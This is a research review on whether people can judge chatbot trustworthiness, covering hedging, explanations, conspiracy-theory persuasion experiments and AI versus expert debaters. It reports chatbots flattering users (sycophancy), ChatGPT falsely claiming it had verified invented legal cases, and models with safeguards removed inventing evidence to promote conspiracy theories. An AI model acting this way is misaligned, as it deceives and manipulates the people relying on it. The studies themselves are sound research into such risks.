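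That defence works only while she can't tell the advisers apart. Once she has good evidence that an adviser is accurate and has no reason to mislead her, a discount suited to strangers in general will make her judgements worse. Such caution does sometimes harm people. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, players with weak evidence rejected honest and cooperative suggestions from better-informed partners on 13% of trials, insisting on the wrong answer and losing as a result.

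## An everyday assistant with no visible motive: which signs of trustworthiness still inform?

Most conversations with chatbots don't involve a commission. Suppose the driver installed her assistant this morning, nobody has told it to persuade her, and its maker earns nothing from hotel bookings. The assistant has no apparent motive to mislead her and no track record she can check, so she may judge it by the signs she would use with a stranger, such as how fluently he talks and how much effort he puts into answering her question.

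A sign of trustworthiness, like an adviser's recommendation, is informative only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose people talk fluently about 80% of the subjects they understand and 30% of those they don't. A listener who was 50% sure that a stranger understood his subject should be 73% sure after hearing him talk about it fluently. But if a chatbot writes fluently 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, someone who was 50% sure that its answer was right should still be 50% sure after seeing that it is fluent.

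### Honest non-signals

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) suggests that several familiar signs of trustworthiness have lost their value. He calls them *honest non-signals* because the chatbot really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities don't indicate what they would in a person. Someone who writes clearly about tax law has probably studied it, and someone who spends an hour on a friend's problem probably cares about her. A language model generates text by predicting likely next words, and it easily produces clear and attentive answers even when they are false.

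People already discount some signals that are easy to produce, such as an advertisement that calls a car the best on the market. Maynard thinks they may not discount a chatbot's answers in the same way, because the answers look as if they took effort, fit the user's own question and don't obviously come from someone trying to sell something.

| Cue | What it suggests in a person | What it suggests in a language model |
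|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Some knowledge of the subject | Very little, since false answers read as well as true ones |
| Hesitation and hedging | Doubt, or sometimes politeness | Sometimes doubt, but also habits from training and the role in its instructions |
| Warmth | Some goodwill, because attention costs time | Training on answers that people liked |
| Effort | Time spent on the problem | Little, if the only sign of it is a long answer |
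| No apparent self-interest | Less reason to mislead | Nothing about the interests of the companies behind it |
| Track record | Competence that usually extends to related subjects | Reliability on similar questions, until the developer changes the system |
| Reputation | Something to lose by being wrong | A developer with something to lose, though rarely over one answer |

Hedging is the hardest of these signs to assess. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, as well as when they are unsure. But confident speakers lose credibility if they turn out to be wrong, so people have some reason to match their confidence to what they know.

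Language models learn to hedge from text written by people, but their later training seems to discourage it. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers human raters will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that reward models score plain statements above hedged ones. In a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, ChatGPT misidentified 67% of the news articles but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

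How often a model hedges can also depend on the role it is given, even when its knowledge stays the same. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee who wanted to impress his boss. When the model played a citizen answering a monarch, it nearly always expressed uncertainty. How well the hedges matched the wrong answers varied enormously between models and roles, and sometimes models hedged more on correct answers. The models included small ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer systems may do better. But users still need to know how a particular system uses a phrase like "I'm not certain" in order to interpret it.

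### What the hypothesis predicts

Maynard presents his idea as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. Even if fluency is uninformative in a chatbot, it doesn't follow that users are misled by it. People learned to be sceptical of advertising, and Maynard accepts that they might learn to read chatbots too. The research he proposes would test whether:

- AI-written text gains credibility that its accuracy doesn't justify, and gains more than equally fluent text by a person.
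- Adding hedges and signs of hesitation reduces this effect.
- Clear statements about a system's limits help users to trust it more accurately.
- People evaluate claims less carefully after long use of AI.
- People notice flattery less often when it comes from an AI than from a person, and it influences them more.

He expects weaker effects when users have been warned, face a high-stakes decision, often discover errors, know the subject or compare several sources. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute. If users in an experiment judged a chatbot accurately, a defender could say that the task had made them unusually careful.

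### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An explanation can improve a user's *discrimination*, meaning how well she accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, or it can lower her *acceptance threshold*, so that she accepts more answers of both kinds. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, calls discrimination "sensitivity" and the threshold "criterion". He adds that someone who trusts an answer because it sounded confident is badly calibrated even if the answer is right.

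In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from an invented model called Theta and then gave their own. The experimenters varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

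| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the experimenters had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer and made people less curious. When a right answer appeared alone, 71.4% of participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28.2% when it came with an explanation.

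Sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Only about 28% of participants clicked a link when they had sources but no explanation. Those clicks could still account for the ten-point fall in agreement with wrong answers if about a third of the people who clicked changed their minds as a result.

Kim and colleagues also found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this, including one that claimed over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because it comes from only three questions and the experimenters didn't control the contradictions. But it suggests that content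 vigilance can still work when the flaw is visible in the explanation itself.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which high-school graduates judged answers to multi-step maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Some also saw the *reasoning trace*, the long text a model generates before its answer, which can look like a record of effort.

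| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But participants who read the full trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than those who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong ones equally often. Arguments on both sides did reduce acceptance of wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, though, so each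 percentage comes from about 100 judgements, and even a 15-point difference could be due to chance.

In both experiments, people still accepted about half or more of the wrong answers in every condition. Explanations may have helped more in the exam study because readers can partly follow the steps of a derivation, whereas an explanation of an unfamiliar fact mostly adds claims they can't check.

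### Length, confidence and warmth

Wording can change users' confidence without making answers more accurate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people generally overestimated how often a model was right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's measured internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

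That result supports Maynard's suggestion that hedges could help if they reflect how likely the answer is to be right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a study in which 210 people judged whether a worker had correctly followed an instruction to place a puzzle piece. Compared with generic messages, hedged messages lowered the average rating of correctness from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100. They lowered acceptance of correct moves only from 79.0% to 73.7%, and people became better at telling correct moves from wrong ones. Ratings were also lower in a smaller, exploratory condition called "self-hedged", but people's ability to tell the moves apart did not improve similarly, so a hedge can make people doubt correct and wrong moves alike.

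Users seem to want to know how confident a system is, but participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said that high confidence in a wrong answer would damage their trust and discourage them from using the system again.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth on 199 people. Participants answered six factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A warm or neutral chatbot gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones, and they could look things up elsewhere while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more if it was warm. The decision to check depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, a general impression like those people form of acquaintances, rather than on the answer.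 Some always checked and others never did, so many were not using cues in the answer to decide when to be careful.

Outside experiments, users leave most chatbot answers unchallenged. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. When replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The answers used phrases such as "research shows" or otherwise invoked some authority in 31.9% of these cases, but contained a written web address in only 1.33%. A language model labelled the data, and some links may be missing from the records. The records also don't show whether users checked a claim elsewhere or whether their doubts were justified.

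### Are sophisticated users more exposed?

Maynard speculates that well-educated and expert users may be more vulnerable. They use AI more, and they may check less because they are confident that they would notice a problem. An expert programmer might catch every invented function name but miss the way a chatbot has framed the problem. Such users may also be better at finding reasons for beliefs that a chatbot has suggested to them. Maynard draws on research by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which more numerate people were more politically polarised, apparently because they used their skills to defend views they already held.

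Maynard calls this speculation and says the same experience could make expert users better judges. The available evidence tends to support that second possibility, at least for factual errors. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they knew the solution, and 46.7% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. Neither experiment measured whether a chatbot had changed how an expert framed a question, so that part of the speculation remains open.

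### Can users learn a chatbot's record?

If the style of an answer reveals little, a track record might be a better guide. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that this works either. He considers five strategies that people use to judge what they read:

- *Authority*. People believe established sources. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it models what people write rather than the world, and so has no concern for truth.
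- *Plausible style*. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, but a chatbot can imitate the style without the knowledge.
- *Plausible content*. A reader can reject an absurd claim from a chatbot. She has less reason to accept a plausible one, because its guesses look the same as its assertions.
- *Calibration*. A reader can test a source on what she already knows and then trust it on the rest.
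- *Sampling*. She can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots adds little, and that someone who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot.

Magnus's objection to calibration comes from his experience with ChatGPT in 2023. It could give a good answer about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then a terrible one about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. It once attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did, so the expert's reliability on topics the reader knows is evidence of reliability on other topics. A chatbot's reliability on one topic is much weaker evidence about the next. Developers also change chatbots between conversations,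 which is why Magnus calls them "moving targets".

Magnus doesn't claim to have shown that nobody could ever trust a chatbot, and parts of his case now look dated. Chatbots can now search the web before answering, though they still make mistakes. His point that chatbots have no concern for truth is also less decisive than it seems, because he readily believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and the website has no concern for truth either. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, hold that an AI system need not understand truth for its outputs to be justified, so long as they reliably track it. They work for Google, which develops such systems, but the view is an old one in philosophy. On this view, a user needs to know how reliable the chatbot is, whatever goes on inside it.

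The best reply to Magnus is that the driver can learn how reliable her assistant is topic by topic. If she checks its road reports, she learns something about those reports without having to assume anything about its recipes or its philosophy. Error rates do seem to vary with the task. Kubsch cites one check in which a leading model, writing research proposals without access to the literature, made up 44.5% of the references. In another, physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe.

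Learning an assistant's record takes a lot of checking, however. An assistant that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 20 answers right in a row. To rule out an error rate of 5% with the same confidence, the driver would need about 60 correct answers in a row, and the developer might update the system before she got there. She also counts only the errors she discovers, so if she discovers half of them, a system that is wrong 10% of the time will seem wrong 5% of the time.

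The reply therefore works best for questions whose answers the user soon learns, such as whether a road is open. It works less well for medicine or history, where she may never find out that she was misled. The questions she checks must also resemble the ones she doesn't, because checking answers about major roads may reveal little about the assistant's accuracy on mountain tracks. The reply also concerns only what users could do, and doesn't establish that they keep such records.

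Magnus may also be too pessimistic about sampling. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. But the experimenters had planted the wrong answers, so a second chatbot was not especially likely to repeat them. Two chatbots trained on much the same text might still share ordinary errors.

### Where a chatbot's motives may lie

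Benevolence is harder to assess than competence, because with a chatbot it could refer to at least three different things:

- *The model's trained dispositions*, such as tendencies to be helpful, to refuse certain requests or to agree with the user.
- *The developer's interests*, such as selling subscriptions or keeping users in the conversation.
- *The deployer's instructions*. A company that builds the model into its own product can tell it how to behave, often without the user seeing what it said.

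An assistant's training, its developer's interests and the interests of the business using it can favour different answers. A hotel chain might use a model trained to give helpful answers, from a developer with no interest in hotels, and instruct it to recommend only the chain's rooms. Users could not detect that instruction from the assistant's friendly manner. They would learn more about the chain's motives by considering who runs the website and how it makes money.

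This complicates Maynard's claim that a chatbot's disinterest is honest. The model may well have no stake in what the user believes, but he acknowledges that the companies behind it can have one. He suggests that users may overlook this because they see the conversation as help rather than persuasion. People's *persuasion knowledge*, their awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how, usually depends on recognising a motive or a tactic.

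A chatbot can mislead its user even if nobody behind it wants it to. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Maynard, found that human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Training on such preferences can teach a model to agree. In the terms of Oktar and colleagues' model, an adviser could give full weight to the listener's reward and still mislead her if he measured that reward by how much the answer pleased her.

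Disagreement from such an assistant is stronger evidence than agreement, just as advice is stronger evidence when it goes against the adviser's own interest. Suppose that half of a user's plans are good, and that her assistant approves 95% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. Its approval should raise her confidence in a plan only from 50% to 58%. If it objects, she should be 86% sure that the plan is bad. The driver had already made a different plan when her assistant recommended Saturday. If the assistant usually agrees with her, its disagreement is a reason to take the advice more seriously.

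The same tendency makes it less useful to ask a chatbot whether it is sure. Kim and colleagues cite many studies in which models changed their answers when users challenged them. A chatbot can also stand by a mistake. In a 2023 court case that Magnus describes, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real. They did not exist, but ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases that it could not consult. So if the driver says "I don't trust you on this" and the assistant withdraws its advice, she learns almost nothing about the snow.

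## A chatbot that argues for and against conspiracy theories: can listeners tell good arguments from bad?

Researchers can also instruct a chatbot to argue its case instead of giving way, and then measure how much it changes people's minds. Several groups have done this with conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret plots of powerful people. Many psychologists hold that people believe these theories to satisfy a need, such as the need to feel in control, and that evidence will therefore do little to change their minds. Arguments had already changed minds on other subjects. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues found that a chatbot giving prepared rebuttals made people's attitudes to genetically modified organisms much more positive, though it worked no better than a list of the same arguments.

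### Talking believers out of their theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The original analysis covered 2,190 believers. Some discussed the theory with the model, which had been given their evidence and instructed to change their minds. The others talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

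Arguing with the chatbot lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both experiments belief fell by about a fifth of its initial level. In the first, 27.4% of those who argued with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. Ten days and two months after the conversation, the researchers found no significant further change in belief among those who had argued with the chatbot.

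These exact figures may need small corrections. In 2026 *Science* warned readers about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and published a dataset with stray rows. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 reduce the main sample to 2,044 but still show a fall of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

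The result looked like strong support for the view that people respond to good arguments even from an unfamiliar source. Participants had no record of the chatbot's accuracy on their theory, but it could answer each participant's own objection. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true. Participants who distrusted AI changed their minds less, but even among those with minimal trust, the typical estimated effect was a 9.8-point fall in belief. Costello and colleagues concluded that people may cling to conspiracy theories because nobody has given them good enough counterevidence.

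A later experiment with 1,297 participants, *Just the facts*, compared eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade them. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade them without counterevidence. According to *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the effect also occurs when people think the AI is a human.

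*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot could also reduce belief in theories about events that had only just happened, without decades of published rebuttals to draw on. As New Atlas reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the 1,514 participants believed conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The chatbot could reduce these beliefs even though little information was available and it had to admit when there wasn't enough to draw a conclusion.

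There are reasons for caution about what changed people's minds. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton said that the needs behind these beliefs remain, and pointed out that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. People may also become less confident without hearing any new evidence. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, believers rated their belief lower after merely reflecting on their reasons or their doubts, and reflection weakened ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, by about as much. These participants had initially rated their belief 6 to 9 out of 10, so they already had some doubts. Reflection didn't change the beliefs of those most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere.

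Averages also hide people who resisted the chatbot because of what they thought of it. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from the 2024 experiments in which participants called the chatbot naive. One complained that it took whatever it read or heard as the truth. This is a fairly sophisticated kind of source vigilance, since the participant doubted whether the chatbot was vigilant towards its own sources. The worry is reasonable for a model that learned from text written by people, but it doesn't show that any particular rebuttal was wrong.

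### The same chatbot on the other side

The 2024 experiments could not show whether listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones, because the chatbot always argued against the conspiracy theory, and the theory was nearly always false. Listeners who were persuaded by any fluent argument would have produced the same results.

About two dozen participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but the group was so small that the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Costello, Pennycook and Rand said an important open question was whether AI persuades people of false claims as well as it persuades them of true ones.

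Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot that promoted a theory was almost always arguing for something false.

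| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
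| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

With its safeguards removed, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. If content vigilance had separated true cases from false ones, the chatbot should have moved people further when it argued for the truth. Given the margin of error, any advantage for the truth was at most about one point on the 100-point scale.

The standard version of GPT-4o, with its ordinary safeguards, gave much the same result. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to. The first result therefore didn't depend on a model that ordinary users would never use, and the safeguards didn't make up for what listeners failed to notice.

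The truth seemed to have an advantage in one respect. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against their theory moved their rating at least 40 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that true arguments may be better at producing large changes of mind. But the scale could explain part of the difference. A rating could fall by 40 points only if it started at 40 or more, and rise by 40 only if it started at 60 or less. The average starting rating was 55, so more people probably had room to fall that far than to rise that far.

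Participants' impressions of the chatbot did not alert them to misleading arguments either. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it (4.1 and 3.8 out of 5) and said that the chatbot promoting the theory told them more that was new to them. They also found it less adversarial than the debunking chatbot and about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after those promoting the theory. Some of this is unsurprising, since participants had chosen theories they found partly credible and the debunking chatbot challenged that judgement. The preference may also not be general. In another analysis in the paper, which pools all four experiments, the ratings favoured debunking.

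In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, three of the most advanced models at the time, could all substantially raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. But when GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote a theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The model's behaviour protected its users, so this result is no evidence that they were more vigilant than users of the other models.

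### Sound reasoning from false premises

The experiment in which Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reveals more about where vigilance fails. They had not preregistered it separately, though it repeated the design of the experiment with the standard model. The instruction made little difference when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, but when the chatbot argued for one, the instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6.

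The chatbot was partly responsible for the weaker effect. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really try, often because it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to these conversations, but their figures suggest a more even split. For belief to rise by 4.6 points overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the remaining conversations, which is still well below 11.9. A little over half of the reduction therefore came from conversations in which the chatbot argued for the theory less persuasively.

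This suggests that listeners may be reasonably good at judging whether premises support a conclusion, while taking the premises on trust. When the chatbot had to build both cases from mostly accurate claims, the case against the theory was more convincing, presumably because the real evidence supported it better. When it could invent evidence, it could make the case for the theory look just as strong. On this reading, the experiments don't conflict with Petty and Cacioppo's finding that students distinguish strong arguments from weak ones when the outcome affects them, because a fabricated document can make a good argument if the listener believes it exists.

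Other results make it less certain that the chatbot's false claims were what persuaded people. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory still rose in the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed and by 11.5 with the standard model. This fits Allen and colleagues' finding that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selectively chosen facts. Comparing conversations by accuracy gives weaker evidence than it seems to, though, because some theories have more suggestive facts supporting them than others, and those theories may have produced the most accurate conversations. The accuracy instruction could also have changed more than the facts, for instance by making the chatbot add context that weakened its case.

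So the experiments leave it unclear how much false claims help a persuader, but they show that such claims do a persuader surprisingly little harm. Nearly nine in ten of Gemini's claims in favour of a theory were false, and belief still rose by 16 points. If participants had recognised even a few of these claims as false and concluded that the chatbot was dishonest, they should have discounted the rest.

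This doesn't show that participants were reasoning badly. Suppose a listener thinks a theory is 50% likely, and the chatbot tells her about a leaked memo. She thinks there is an 80% chance that such a memo would exist if the theory were true, and a 20% chance if it were false. If she is sure that the chatbot reports only real memos, her confidence in the theory should rise to 80%. If she is sure that it would invent a memo whenever there wasn't one, her confidence should stay at 50%. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it would invent one when there wasn't one, her confidence should rise to about 66%. This rise is reasonable given what she knows. Any error must be in her estimate of the chatbot's honesty, which is a matter of source vigilance.

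Participants had some reason to make that estimate low, because the consent form said that information in the study might not be accurate. But it didn't say that a particular chatbot was allowed to invent evidence, and regular chatbot users see general warnings about mistakes all the time.

### Unsure listeners, unchecked facts and a missing opponent

Participants who are unsure about a theory have little to check a new claim against, like Richter's students when they read about unfamiliar facts. The researchers had good reason to choose unsure people, because any difference between believers who heard the case against and sceptics who heard the case for could have come from the kind of people they were. But this choice means the experiments don't show whether a chatbot could persuade a confident sceptic that the moon landing was a hoax.

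The 2024 experiments suggest that firm beliefs only partly protect people from persuasion, since believers also moved by 12 to 17 points. But they were moving towards the truth, and some may already have had doubts. A fair test would need an equally energetic chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories to committed sceptics. If committed believers moved but the sceptics barely did, people would be better at telling true cases from false ones than the 2026 results imply. Those results would still apply to people who consult a chatbot because they don't know what to think.

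Participants also had little opportunity to check facts. In the first three experiments, a typical conversation lasted between five and six minutes, and in that time the chatbot made 12 or 13 specific, checkable claims about the theory. Costello and colleagues describe one participant who was unsure whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot gave her invented evidence, and her confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99. An online search might have prevented this, and someone with more time or more at stake might have done one.

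The short conversations probably exaggerate how helpless people are against invented facts. But giving people an hour and a search engine would help only those who used them, and it is doubtful how many would. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored the links they saw, and some of Yazan and colleagues' participants never checked anything.

The lack of an opposing speaker may matter more, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict. Participants facing a single chatbot had to find the flaws in its arguments alone, and those already half inclined to believe the conspiracy theory had little motive to look for them.

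Afterwards, the researchers gave everyone who had heard the case for a theory a written notice that the chatbot might have used false information. These participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. With the standard model, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level. The belief of the participant who had been persuaded about the chemicals fell from 99 to 10.

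This is good evidence that people don't cling to a false belief merely because a chatbot has just persuaded them of it, but weaker evidence that they can judge between two opposing cases. The correction both told them that their first source was unreliable and gave them reasons to reject its claims, so either could have caused the fall in belief. They may also have agreed with whichever chatbot they heard from last. The fourth experiment is some evidence against this, because participants received a correction whichever side they had heard, and the correction reversed the effect of promoting the conspiracy theory but preserved the effect of debunking it. But GPT-4o had identified the false claims for them. Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, because leaving participants misled would have been unethical.

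A better test would have two chatbots argue with each other in front of the participant, without saying which was dishonest. Listeners who can use each side's objections to find flaws in the other's arguments should end up closer to the truth than they started, while those who just average the two cases should end up roughly where they began.

General distrust of AI is a poor substitute for hearing an opponent argue the other side. Across the four experiments, participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Distrust therefore seems to affect how readily people accept any argument more than how well they tell sound arguments from unsound ones. If true and false cases are equally persuasive, resisting both equally protects a listener on balance only when chatbots argue for falsehoods more often than for truths.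 For example, distrust would leave the driver worse off if her assistant's snow forecasts were usually right rather than invented.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After participants heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by under nine points after a conversation with Claude or Grok, an increase that was not quite statistically significant, and did not clearly change after one with Gemini.

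Costello and colleagues call this a truth advantage in what people share, and suggest that participants may have been cautious because spreading false claims can damage their reputation. This would fit Sperber's argument that an audience's vigilance keeps speakers honest, since participants would have more reason to hold back if they expected sceptical readers. But the caution may have had little to do with the quality of the argument. Posting in favour of any conspiracy theory, true or false, can be embarrassing, and someone who suspected the truth about MK Ultra before it became public might have kept quiet for the same reason.

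## A chatbot against champion debaters: what happens when there is too much to check

The chatbots that argued about conspiracy theories made about a dozen checkable claims in five or six minutes. Other chatbots have made three times as many in one conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with skilled human persuaders, then limited how much and how fast the models could write to see whether they would lose their advantage.

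Their four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The experimenters didn't say whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. The experimenters instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade people by giving them information.

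| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for being persuasive.

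### Slowing the chatbot down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

The software could simply hold back each reply, for 92 seconds on average. Length was harder to control, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The experimenters therefore gave each model a new target every day:

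(E − pM)/(1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. For example, if E is 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60, the next target is (51 − 24)/0.6, or 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

The experimenters also brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have said instead. In a comparison limited to conversations from the same experiment, the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points and the coached ones by 4.1.

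The restricted AI had no lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Its conversations lasted about as many turns as the unrestricted AI's (6.4 and 6.5), so people leaving early doesn't explain why it did worse.

However, the restriction changed several things at once. It made replies shorter, gave people more time to think between them, and cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered most. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. But participants may have rated the arguments as weaker because they had changed their minds less.

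Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the groups changed agreement. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

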